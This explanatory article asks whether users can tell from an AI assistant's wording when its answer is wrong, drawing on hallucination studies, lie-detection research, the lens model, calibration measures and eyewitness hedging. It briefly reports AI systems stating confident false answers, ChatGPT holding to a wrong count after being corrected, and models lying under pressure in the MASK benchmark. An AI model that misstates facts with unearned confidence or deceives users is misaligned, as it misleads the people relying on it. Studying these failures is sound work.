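# Can users tell from an AI assistant's wording when it is unreliable?

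## What it would mean for wording to reveal an unreliable answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a question. Some of their answers are false. Researchers call a plausible false answer a hallucination, and it often reads just like a true one. A user who does not know the answer and does not look it up can judge it only by the assistant's words.

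In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT replied that he had completed "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The title and year were wrong. DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, university and year, and their titles and years were also wrong. None of the three models searched the web. A user could have noticed the disagreement by comparing the three answers, but ChatGPT's answer alone expressed no doubt.

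Some errors are easier for a user to catch. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounted the letter e in a word and then stuck to its count. Anyone who can spell the word can check the count. Medical questions are closer to the dissertation case, because a person without medical training can rarely check the reply from memory. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 25% of US adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms.

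### Honest errors and lies

Psychologists define lying narrowly. *The Brunswik Lens Model* (Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues, 2024) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the speaker considers untrue. By that definition, a speaker who is merely mistaken is not lying, however confident they sound, so what ChatGPT said about the dissertation may not have been a lie.

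Kalai and colleagues explain answers like the one about the dissertation as guesses. Most tests of language models are scored like school exams, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know." Developers who optimize for such tests end up with models that guess. The same researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

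Whether a model "knows" that it is making an error seems to vary from one error to the next. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) a description that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist it described. They also asked about the relevant facts in two separate questions. For 36% to 80% of the wrong choices, depending on the model and its settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. The models therefore often had the facts but failed to apply them. This counts as knowing only in a limited sense, because nothing in the experiment shows that the models detected a conflict as they answered. The researchers also designed the questions to be confusable, so the percentages are weak evidence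 of how common such errors are in ordinary use.

A model's certainty probably matters more to its wording than its knowledge does. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the correct fact and whether it is certain of the wrong answer it gives. It reports that three small open models made high-certainty errors even on facts they reliably got right when asked directly. Certainty here means internal confidence, which researchers measure from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, or from how often its repeated answers agree. Users normally do not see this confidence, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) points out. A developer could in principle train a model to express doubt whenever its internal confidence is low. That would help with the birthday question,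 where the answer changed on every attempt, but not with errors the model makes with high internal confidence.

Models can also produce something closer to a real lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested honesty separately from accuracy and found that leading models of the time often lied under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses "deception" more broadly than psychologists do, to cover misleading output that comes from either a side effect of training or the pursuit of a goal.

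Research on lies is still a useful comparison because its participants face much the same task as users of an AI assistant. They have to decide whether to believe a statement they cannot check. The researchers know the truth, so they can count the mistakes. Across decades of these studies, people get only about 54% of their judgments right.

The comparison is imperfect because a liar knows the truth and has a reason to hide it, and the effort of hiding it may show. A model that guesses is not hiding anything. Its doubt might therefore be easy to put into words, but it might also have no doubt to express. Readers of text also have no face or voice to study. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, add that people's usual defenses against misinformation, weighing the reliability of a source and the plausibility of its claim, work less well with machines. Users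 can examine only the assistant's reply, not the reasoning or intention behind it, and they are often asking because they lack the knowledge to judge its content.

### Brunswik's lens model

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised the lens model, a simple way to analyze judgments of this kind. In the model, a person judges something they cannot observe directly by using cues they can observe. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives a medical example. Physicians used biopsy slides as cues to estimate how long patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, would survive. Researchers then compared each estimate with how many months the patient actually lived.

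A judgment like this can fail in two ways. The features of the slide may have little to do with survival, in which case even the best physician will do badly. Or the features may be informative, but the physician attends to the wrong ones. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is related to the truth, and cue use is how strongly it is related to the person's judgment. Psychologists usually express both as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

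In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) applied the model to lie detection to find out whether people miss lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars give few good cues. People can use a cue that has no validity. For example, Blackhurst and colleagues mention that many people take averted eyes as a sign of lying, although it is an unreliable one.

When a user judges whether an assistant's answer is wrong, the cues are features of the text, which could include its length. The most obvious candidates are words about certainty. A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt, as in "I'm not sure, but the title may have been..." A strengthener signals certainty, as in "I'm certain that the title was..." A plain statement, such as ChatGPT's answer about the dissertation, has neither.

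A reader who wants to tell good answers from bad ones by their hedges needs both halves of the lens. The assistant has to hedge more often when it is wrong, and the reader has to believe hedged answers less. With one cue, and a reader whose other reasons for doubt have nothing to do with the actual errors, the arithmetic is a multiplication:

$$\text{accuracy of the judgments} = \text{cue validity} \times \text{cue use}$$

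where accuracy is also a correlation, between the reader's doubts and the errors. If either factor is zero, so is the result. The general version, the lens model equation, also handles several cues at once and any knowledge that the judge draws from elsewhere.

Cue validity and cue use call for different studies. To measure cue validity, researchers need a large set of answers and must record which are wrong and which contain hedges. Ordinary accuracy tests are not enough because, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out, they score only correctness, so a wrong answer given with full confidence counts the same as one given with suitable doubt. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that, for human judges, researchers can only infer cue use from the judgments themselves. The cleanest way to do this is to show people the same answer with and without a hedge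 and compare how much they believe it.

### An example with ten answers

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions and gets six right. It hedges one of the six right answers and two of the four wrong ones, and states the rest plainly.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Plain | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| All | 6 | 4 | 40% |

Here, a hedged answer is more than twice as likely to be wrong as a plain one, and the correlation between hedging and being wrong (the cue validity) is about 0.36. A reader who doubts every hedged answer and believes every plain one has a cue use of 1, so their judgments also correlate at 0.36 with whether the answers are wrong. The correlation is 0.18 for a reader who responds half as strongly (a cue use of 0.5). A reader who ignores hedges has a cue use of 0 and gets no information from them.

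Reliance means acting on an assistant's answer, which is different from judging whether it is right. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. In the example, a user who accepts everything overrelies four times. A user who rejects every hedged answer overrelies twice and underrelies once, which makes seven good decisions out of ten instead of six. The hedges are more useful if the user can look things up, because checking the three hedged answers catches two errors without rejecting the right answer. But people sometimes use an answer they doubt, for instance because they have nothing better. In one experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that helped people spot wrong answers did not make their own final answers more accurate.

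### Discrimination and calibration

Researchers who study confidence distinguish between discrimination, which is how well a judgment separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a common measure of each. Both measures work equally well for an assistant's stated confidence, its internal confidence or a reader's belief in its answers.

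The measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect. To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer, gives a full point when the right answer has the higher rating and half a point when the two ratings are equal, and divides by the number of pairs:

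$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W}\sum_{i=1}^{N_R}\sum_{j=1}^{N_W}\left[\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\right]$$

Here $N_R$ and $N_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $c_i$ is the confidence rating of the $i$-th right answer, $c_j$ is the rating of the $j$-th wrong answer, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

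In the ten answers, a plain statement counts as higher confidence and a hedge as lower. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In 10 pairs, the right answer is plain and the wrong one is hedged, and these score one point each. In 12 pairs, both answers have the same form, and these score half a point each, for 6 points. In the last 2 pairs, the right answer is hedged and the wrong one is plain, and these score nothing. The AUC is 16/24, or about 0.67. The half points matter a great deal for a cue with only two levels because ties are so common. Without the half points, the result would be 10/24, or 0.42, and a useful hedge would look worse than guessing.

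The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It requires numbers. One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

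$N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in that bin, and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of its answers that are right. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

A hedge comes without a number, so the reader has to supply one. Suppose a reader takes a plain statement to mean a 90% chance of being right and a hedge to mean 40%, when the plain answers are right 71% of the time and the hedged ones 33%. The ECE is then about 0.15, mostly from overestimating the plain answers. With practice, the reader might learn to use 71% and 33% instead, and the ECE would fall to zero. The AUC would still be 0.67, because learning how often each kind of answer is right corrects the reader's calibration but doesn't make this hedge any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

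Calibration can be perfect even when there is no discrimination. Suppose the assistant said "I'm 60% sure" with each of its ten answers. Six of the ten are right, so average confidence matches accuracy and the ECE is zero. But every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so the AUC is 0.5. The user would know that about four answers were wrong, but not which ones.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, a speaker who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. On the ten answers, this speaker would have a perfect AUC of 1 but a poor ECE of about 0.40. A user who took the numbers at face value would accept all ten answers, including the four wrong ones, while one who had noticed the pattern could avoid every mistake by rejecting the answers marked 99%.

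## How well people tell lies from truths

Psychologists study lie detection by asking some people to lie or tell the truth and asking others to judge which they are doing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of many such studies. It covers 206 documents, the oldest from 1941, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages. In a typical experiment, 41 judges watched 16 strangers speak for just under a minute each, and half of the messages were lies. The judges had no training and no lie detector, and they had to decide on the spot.

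People were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Results changed little from one experiment to another. Fewer than one group of judges in seven averaged above 60%, and the best group reached 73%. The most extreme averages came from groups that made few judgments, as chance would produce. In the largest experiment, 161 people made 10,304 judgments and got 54.3% of them right.

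### Lie detection as an AUC

Accuracy depends partly on how readily a judge calls something a lie. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell lies and truths apart. It assumes that every message gives the judge an impression of how deceptive it is, and that the judge calls it a lie if the impression is strong enough. In the simplest version, the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for lies and one for truths. The distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is called d′:

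$$d' = z(\text{share of lies called lies}) - z(\text{share of truths called lies})$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The judges called 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths lies, which gives:

$$d' = z(0.47) - z(0.39) \approx -0.08 - (-0.28) = 0.20$$

Under the same assumptions, the AUC follows directly, where $\Phi$ is the reverse of $z$ and turns a position back into a share:

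$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.14) \approx 0.56$$

A randomly chosen lie would therefore seem more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth about 56% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.56. Bond and DePaulo do not report an AUC, so this figure is converted from their two percentages. They did calculate d′ separately for 207 groups of judges, and the mean of 0.24 and median of 0.22 give almost the same AUC. The 0.56 estimates how well the judges' finer impressions separate lies from truths. Their "lie" and "truth" verdicts alone, with half a point for each tie, would give an AUC of 0.54.

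The meta-analysis also reports an average difference of about 0.40 standard deviations between judgments of truths and lies, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But these standard deviations mostly measure how much judges differ from one another, and judges differ little, so even a small average advantage looks sizable on this scale. The 0.40 figure cannot be used in the AUC formula, which needs the spread of impressions across messages.

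### Lies in writing

Most of the judges saw and heard the speaker, whereas users of AI assistants mostly read. Judges seem to do almost as well without seeing the speaker's face. Across all the studies, people who had both picture and sound got 54.0% right, people who only listened got 53.0%, and people who watched silent video got 50.5%.

The best evidence on written messages comes from experiments that presented messages in more than one form. In ten comparisons, readers of transcripts told lies from truths better than viewers of silent video. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who heard the speaker, with or without video. In five comparisons, readers judged messages true less often than people who both saw and heard the speaker. The 54% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to accuracy with text, although the truth bias (the tendency to judge messages true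 more often than false) may be weaker.

A transcript is still a record of speech, and writers have more time to prepare than speakers do. In 24 comparisons, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly worse at telling lies from truths when the speakers had prepared what they said.

### Why people miss lies

People might look for the wrong signs of lying, or there might be few good signs to find. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) is a meta-analysis of 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible signs relate to lying. Many had little or no visible connection with it. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming than truth tellers, and their stories were less convincing. Their stories also contained fewer ordinary imperfections, such as corrections or admissions that they could not remember something.

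One of the better cues, the amount of detail, is also available in writing. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) write in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* that it is the most diagnostic of the verbal cues researchers have often examined. Truth tellers give more detail than liars, by 0.55 standard deviations. This difference is between messages, so the AUC formula applies and gives an AUC of about 0.65. Detail may be less useful with an assistant, which can easily invent it. ChatGPT's wrong answer about the dissertation, for example, included a full title, a university and a year.

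*Why do lie-catchers fail?* compares the cues that correlate with lying to the cues that make judges suspicious. The table shows six of these cues, with the wording reversed where necessary so that every correlation is positive.

| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with judges' suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Few details | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Message seems inconsistent or ambivalent | 0.19 | 0.49 |
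| Voice sounds uncertain | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Story seems implausible | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Speaker averts their gaze | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Speaker seems incompetent | 0.02 | 0.59 |

Judges reacted to all six cues more strongly than was warranted. An uncertain voice, for instance, was about three times as closely related to judges' suspicion as to actual lying. This cue comes closest to an AI assistant's hedges, but it describes how a speaker sounds. Admitting a memory gap, which also expresses uncertainty, was a mild sign of honesty.

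Despite these exaggerated reactions, the judges mostly relied on the right cues. Across 57 cues, those more strongly linked with lying also tended to be more strongly linked with suspicion, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.72 in 25 samples where the same researchers had measured both links. There was no sign that judges mistook any mark of honesty for a mark of lying. People around the world name averted gaze as a sign of lying, but it influenced the judges less than many other cues did. Apparent incompetence is the most striking mismatch in the table, but its correlation with lying comes from only 90 speakers.

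Researchers can use the lens model to compare the two explanations when judges use several cues at once. In this version, accuracy is the product of three numbers: how well the cues predict lying, how well the same cues predict the judgments, and how closely the two sets of predictions match.

$$0.21 = 0.36 \times 0.63 \times 0.93$$

The smallest of these numbers is 0.36, for how well the cues predict the truth, so weak cues are the main limit on accuracy. If judges gave every cue its proper relative weight, the last number would rise to 1, but accuracy would only go from 0.21 to 0.23. In other areas where researchers have used the lens model, cues predict the truth at about 0.80. If cues to lying were that good and the judges stayed the same, accuracy would be about 0.47.

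The 0.93 is somewhat uncertain because the researchers calculated it by dividing accuracy by the other two numbers, assuming that the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated. When they used a more realistic assumption from other lens model studies, they got between 0.73 and 0.86. The 0.21 is also rough for this purpose, because it comes from the same comparison as the 0.40 standard deviations. The correlation for a single verdict on a single message, calculated from the 47% and 61%, is below 0.1. But the evidence from the 57 cues does not depend on this calculation, and it also suggests that weak cues are a bigger problem than wrong beliefs about them.

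Statistical formulas that combine several cues can tell lies from truths better than people can. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected studies that used such formulas with two or more cues, covering 26,866 messages. They estimated that the formulas would classify about 68% of new messages correctly, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74, compared with 0.56 for human judges. Accuracy did not vary significantly with the share of cues that were written, spoken or visible.

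Researchers build the formulas from many known lies and truths told in similar situations, a record that someone judging a stranger usually lacks. Even so, the gap between 54% and 68% means that weak cues don't fully explain people's low accuracy. The messages contain usable information, and people without help extract only part of it. The formulas would still get about a third of new messages wrong.

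### Experts and training

In a second meta-analysis in 2008, Bond and DePaulo checked whether the average hid people who were much better at this than others. They found that individuals barely differ in their ability. Short tests can easily make the differences look larger. If 41 judges have a 54% chance of being right about each of 16 messages, about three of them will score 75% or more by luck alone.

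Professional experience makes little difference either. In a meta-analysis by Aamodt and Custer, professionals such as police officers and judges averaged 55.5% accuracy and lay people 54.2%, and the difference was not significant. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts and non-experts judged the same messages, and the experts were no more accurate. Across the wider literature, experts were more skeptical, judging 52% of messages true, compared with 56% for non-experts.

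Knowing the speaker helps slightly. In 21 comparisons, judges who had already seen a speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges who had not. Regular users of an assistant might benefit similarly, but these judges were learning how one person behaves, and an assistant's style may not vary with the truth of its answers the way a person's behavior does.

Across 30 experiments that compared trained with untrained judges, training raised accuracy modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation. That would be roughly four percentage points on a test of 20 messages, if most of the variation between judges' scores is due to chance. Training judges on what people say worked better than training them on body language or tone of voice. Telling judges whether they had been right was among the weaker methods, raising accuracy by about 0.19 standard deviations in four experiments.

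Part of the effect comes from what training teaches people to look for. In the eleven experiments that reported lies and truths separately, trained judges caught more lies but became no better at recognizing truths. When trainers taught signs of honesty instead, judges improved only on truths. Programs with long lists of cues have had limited success. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent $900 million on a program that taught airport security staff to screen passengers for 92 cues.

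If the cues are the main limit, making liars produce clearer cues should help more. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* reviews interview methods that aim to do this, such as asking unexpected questions, encouraging people to say more, and making the interview mentally harder. With these methods, people correctly identified 67% of lies and 67% of truths. The nearest equivalent for a user may be to ask an assistant the same question several times. Doing so revealed that the answers about Adam Kalai's birthday were guesses, which a single reply would not have shown.

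### The truth bias and rare lies

In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges called about 57% of messages true, although in most experiments only half were. This bias toward belief is probably stronger in daily life, where nobody asks people to consider whether each statement is a lie. People who talked with the speaker judged 65% of messages true, compared with about 56% for people who observed the speaker talking with someone else, but the conversation partners were no better at telling lies from truths.

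The communication scholar Timothy Levine explains the bias with truth-default theory, which holds that people normally accept what others tell them without considering whether it is false. They start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, or a warning from someone else. Since most of what people hear is honest, this habit usually serves them well. *The Source of the Truth Bias* offers a rival account, based on four experiments on why the bias weakens as people process a statement. Having more time to think did not explain the change. The last experiment supported the idea that people believe a statement when it seems internally consistent. That would matter for AI assistants, whose false answers are often coherent.

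Suspicion makes people catch more lies but also reject more truths, so their overall accuracy stays about the same when lies and truths are equally common. Outside the laboratory, they rarely are. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data in light of truth-default theory and examines the consequences of the usual 50:50 split between lies and truths in experiments.

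The consequences are large. Suppose only 10% of 1,000 messages are lies, and judges still recognize 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

| | Lies | Truths | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says "lie" | 47 | 351 | 398 |
| Judge says "truth" | 53 | 549 | 602 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judges are now right about 596 messages, or 60%, instead of 54%. They score higher only because more of the messages are true, and they are better at recognizing truths than lies. In experiments that varied the mix, accuracy did rise in a straight line with the share of truths.

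Yet a message the judges call a lie is only slightly more likely to be one than a message picked at random. Of the 398 messages they call lies, 47 are lies, or about 12%, compared with 10% of all messages. Someone who believed every message would be right 90% of the time. If 10% of an assistant's answers were wrong and a user was no better at spotting them, most of the answers the user rejected would be right, and the user would still accept more than half of the wrong ones.

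The calculation assumes that judges do not adjust to the proportion of lies. People who expect few lies would probably accuse less often, which would bring their accuracy closer to 90% but make them miss more of the lies. A higher threshold for accusing someone changes which mistakes people make, but the AUC stays at 0.56.

### Higher stakes

Critics of this research object that laboratory lies are too trivial. A student who lies about an opinion for an experiment risks almost nothing, whereas a suspect who lies in a police interview may face prison. Frank and Ekman argued in 1997 that high stakes produce guilt and fear, which show in the face and voice. If so, high-stakes lies would be easier to detect than the experiments suggest.

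Hartwig and Bond tested this by comparing studies with different stakes. In 16 samples, the speakers were highly motivated, mostly because they were lying to cover up a crime. Cues predicted lying about equally well in these samples (0.55) and in samples where speakers had no special motivation (0.54). Strong emotion made no significant difference either. One explanation is that honest people are also afraid when the stakes are high. An innocent suspect has reason to worry that the police won't believe them, and may look as nervous as a guilty one.

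The evidence on motivation is mixed. *Cues to deception* reports stronger cues when liars were motivated to succeed. Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly more accurate with motivated speakers in experiments that varied motivation directly, but found no significant difference in accuracy across the literature as a whole. Judges did believe motivated speakers less often, whether the speakers were lying or telling the truth.

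The objection is weaker still for written messages, since it mostly concerns emotion that shows in the face and voice. In a 1983 experiment by DePaulo, Lanier and Davis, motivation made liars easier to catch when judges had nonverbal cues, but harder when judges had only the words.

A more serious limitation is that judges in the experiments cannot check what they are told. When researchers asked people how they had discovered a real lie, few said the liar's behavior gave it away at the time. People usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

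## How people read words of doubt from other people

Someone who is unsure can say so, unlike a liar, who has to hide what they know. Whether this helps the listener depends first on whether both of them mean the same thing by words such as "possible" and "likely."

### What probability words mean

In a typical experiment on words of doubt, participants read a sentence such as "it is possible that the train will be late" and estimate the probability the speaker had in mind. In some experiments, they also give the lowest and highest probabilities that would fit. In others, researchers record which words speakers choose for a known probability. Ulmer and colleagues report that studies of both kinds put "possible" anywhere between 17% and 89%, with an average of 42%.

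Some of the variation comes from the event being described. In 1986, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. If a forecaster calls rain "likely," the chance would seem higher in a wet month than in a dry one. This is a sensible way to read a vague word, because the base rate (how often such events happen) helps narrow down what the word means. But people who ask an AI assistant about a subject often know little about it, so they have little idea of the base rate.

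The severity of an event also affects how people read words of doubt. Bonnefon and Villejoubert found in 2006 that people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A likely reason is that people soften bad news. Speakers hedge more when the consequences are serious, and listeners seem to allow for this by reading the hedge as tact. People also hedge to be polite to a boss or teacher, or to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. Hedges made for these reasons are weak evidence of how much the speaker knows.

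### The climate panel's likelihood phrases

One solution is to give each phrase an official meaning. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, for example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Many organizations have similar dictionaries, but few have been tested empirically, according to Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*.

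Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's phrases for uncertainty on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the panel intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought it could have meant.

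The volunteers were in four groups. One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the IPCC's table of official meanings at any time. The third saw the official range of numbers beside each phrase, and the fourth saw a narrower range within it. The table below compares the first two groups, who saw only words in the text, with the last two, who also saw numbers there.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, words and numbers |
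|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

People understood the general direction of the phrases but not the finer distinctions. When the text had no numbers, the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely." A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Overall, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official range when the text had only words, compared with 41% when it also had numbers.

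Access to the official table helped only a little. In the group without the table, 6% of the ranges people gave for a phrase fell entirely within the official range, compared with 14% in the group with it. These figures exclude "more likely than not," which is not in the IPCC's guidelines.

The estimates were mostly too close to 50%. Budescu (2016) later told a meeting of the panel that the public had read the phrases this way in every sample tested. Some of this bias is hard to avoid, because a reader who misjudges "very likely" has much more room to go too low than too high. The results for the negative phrases may also exaggerate the problem. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as one in which it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent, and some readers may have lost track of what was unlikely.

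Readers can disagree about what a phrase means and still tell right answers from wrong ones. Budescu and colleagues found that each person's estimates for a phrase were stable from one sentence to the next. Someone who always takes "very likely" to mean 75% when the speaker means 95% can still rank a "very likely" claim above a "likely" one, and only the ranking matters for the AUC. Getting the order of the phrases wrong is more harmful. Among people who saw only words, 64% misordered at least some phrases, and adding numbers reduced this to 50%.

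People tend to prefer hearing uncertainty as a number but expressing it in words. Numbers are clearer, though they can suggest more precision than the speaker has. A person who says "65%" may mean only "somewhat more likely than not."

### What the voice reveals

A listener can understand exactly what a speaker means by "likely" and still be misled, because the speaker may overestimate their own knowledge. Listeners might do better if they could judge how much a speaker knows.

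Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, had people answer general knowledge questions aloud and say how strongly they felt they knew each answer. Other people then listened to the replies and judged whether the speaker knew the answer. Listeners thought the speaker was less likely to know the answer if it came after a long pause or with a rising intonation. When the speaker gave no answer, a long pause made listeners think the speaker was more likely to know it.

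The researchers edited the recordings so that replies came after either one second or five, to check that the pause itself was responsible, and found the same pattern. Listeners doubted answers more when the pause contained an "um" or "uh" than when it was silent. These sounds also made them more inclined to think that someone who gave no answer actually knew it.

These experiments show that listeners use such cues, but they don't show how well the cues help listeners tell right answers from wrong ones. Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues measured this directly in *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners* (2025). They interviewed 51 people who had watched a film of a staged crime and cut the interviews into 3,344 short statements, about 77% of them correct. Witnesses spoke faster, louder and with shorter pauses when they were right.

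The researchers then played some of the clips to 277 listeners in Sweden, the United States and India. Half of these statements were correct. The listeners knew that the witnesses were sincere, and the researchers asked them to focus on the voice instead of the words. They judged 65% of the correct statements and 59% of the wrong ones to be correct, an accuracy of 53%. The average d′ was 0.19, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55. This is almost the same as the 0.56 for lies, and the listeners showed a similar bias toward belief.

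The witnesses spoke Swedish, which the American and Indian listeners did not understand. The Swedish listeners were not significantly better at judging accuracy, but they were better at judging confidence. Their ratings of how confident a witness sounded correlated at 0.19 with the witness's own confidence, compared with 0.04 for the Americans and 0.01 for the Indians. Understanding the words therefore seems to help people recognize doubt, even when they are trying to listen only to the voice. The test was harder than ordinary conversation, because the clips averaged about four seconds and the listeners did not hear the interviewer's questions.

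An uncertain voice can also make an honest person seem dishonest. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, found that people judge certainty and honesty from the same features of speech. This may help explain why an uncertain voice made judges so suspicious in the research on lies. Readers of text avoid this confusion but also lose any information they would have gotten from the voice.

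### What the words reveal

Hedges carry over from speech to writing, and they can be informative. In *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson, 2019), 22 students watched a one-minute film of a staged stabbing and answered questions about it. The researchers counted the hedges in each answer, such as "I think," "maybe" or "something like that." They also counted pauses longer than two seconds, filler words such as "well," and sounds such as "uh."

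Wrong statements contained more hedges, long pauses and filler words. Sounds such as "uh" had no significant relationship with accuracy. The statistical model for hedges can be converted into percentages, which show how much a single hedge mattered:

| Hedges in the statement | Chance that it was right |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| One | 75% |
| Two | 61% |

Each extra hedge roughly halved the odds that a statement was right. Most statements with one or two hedges were still right, so the hedges are more useful for deciding which details to check than which to reject.

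The researchers' explanation is that a wrong memory takes more effort to retrieve. People seem to judge their memories partly by how easily they come to mind, so the extra effort lowers their confidence and shows in what they say. The relationship also seems to last, since hedges and delays still predicted accuracy two weeks after the event in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*.

Readers make some use of these cues, but less than they could. In two experiments reported in *Judging the accuracy of eyewitness testimonies using retrieval effort cues* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson, 2021), people read transcripts of testimony and judged whether each statement was correct. They did better than chance but found the task difficult, and police detectives did no better than lay people. Telling readers about the cues improved their judgments significantly in only one of the two experiments.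 A simple rule based only on the cues did at least as well as the readers, and in the best case much better.

The way people justify an answer gives some information about whether it is right. In *Detecting recollection*, Gamoran, Lieberman and colleagues (2024) gave participants written explanations of why someone believed they recognized something, and asked whether the memory was right. The participants did better than chance, and about as well as a machine-learning program. They also rated how vivid, specific and confident each explanation was. These ratings contained more information about accuracy than the participants' own verdicts did, so the participants had noticed useful features of the text without fully using them.

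Computer analysis also suggests that a witness's own words are worth recording. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022), in *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, studied what witnesses said about their confidence after identifying someone in a police lineup. The wording helped to predict whether they were right, even when the researchers already had a numerical confidence rating. Greenspan and Heaton, in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, used a language model to score such statements. The scores predicted accuracy about as well as the witnesses' own numerical ratings, and the vagueness of a statement gave further information about accuracy.

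Some people's wording is a better guide to their accuracy than others'. Grabman, in *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements*, found that people who are good at recognizing faces also use language that better separates their right identifications from their wrong ones. Weaker witnesses make more errors, and those errors are harder to detect from their wording.

### Confidence and credibility

Believing confident people is often reasonable. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025) compares a laboratory experiment with a study of real Houston police lineups. In both, more confident witnesses were more often right. When they identified the suspect with high confidence, they were right about 97% of the time, assuming half of the lineups contained the culprit.

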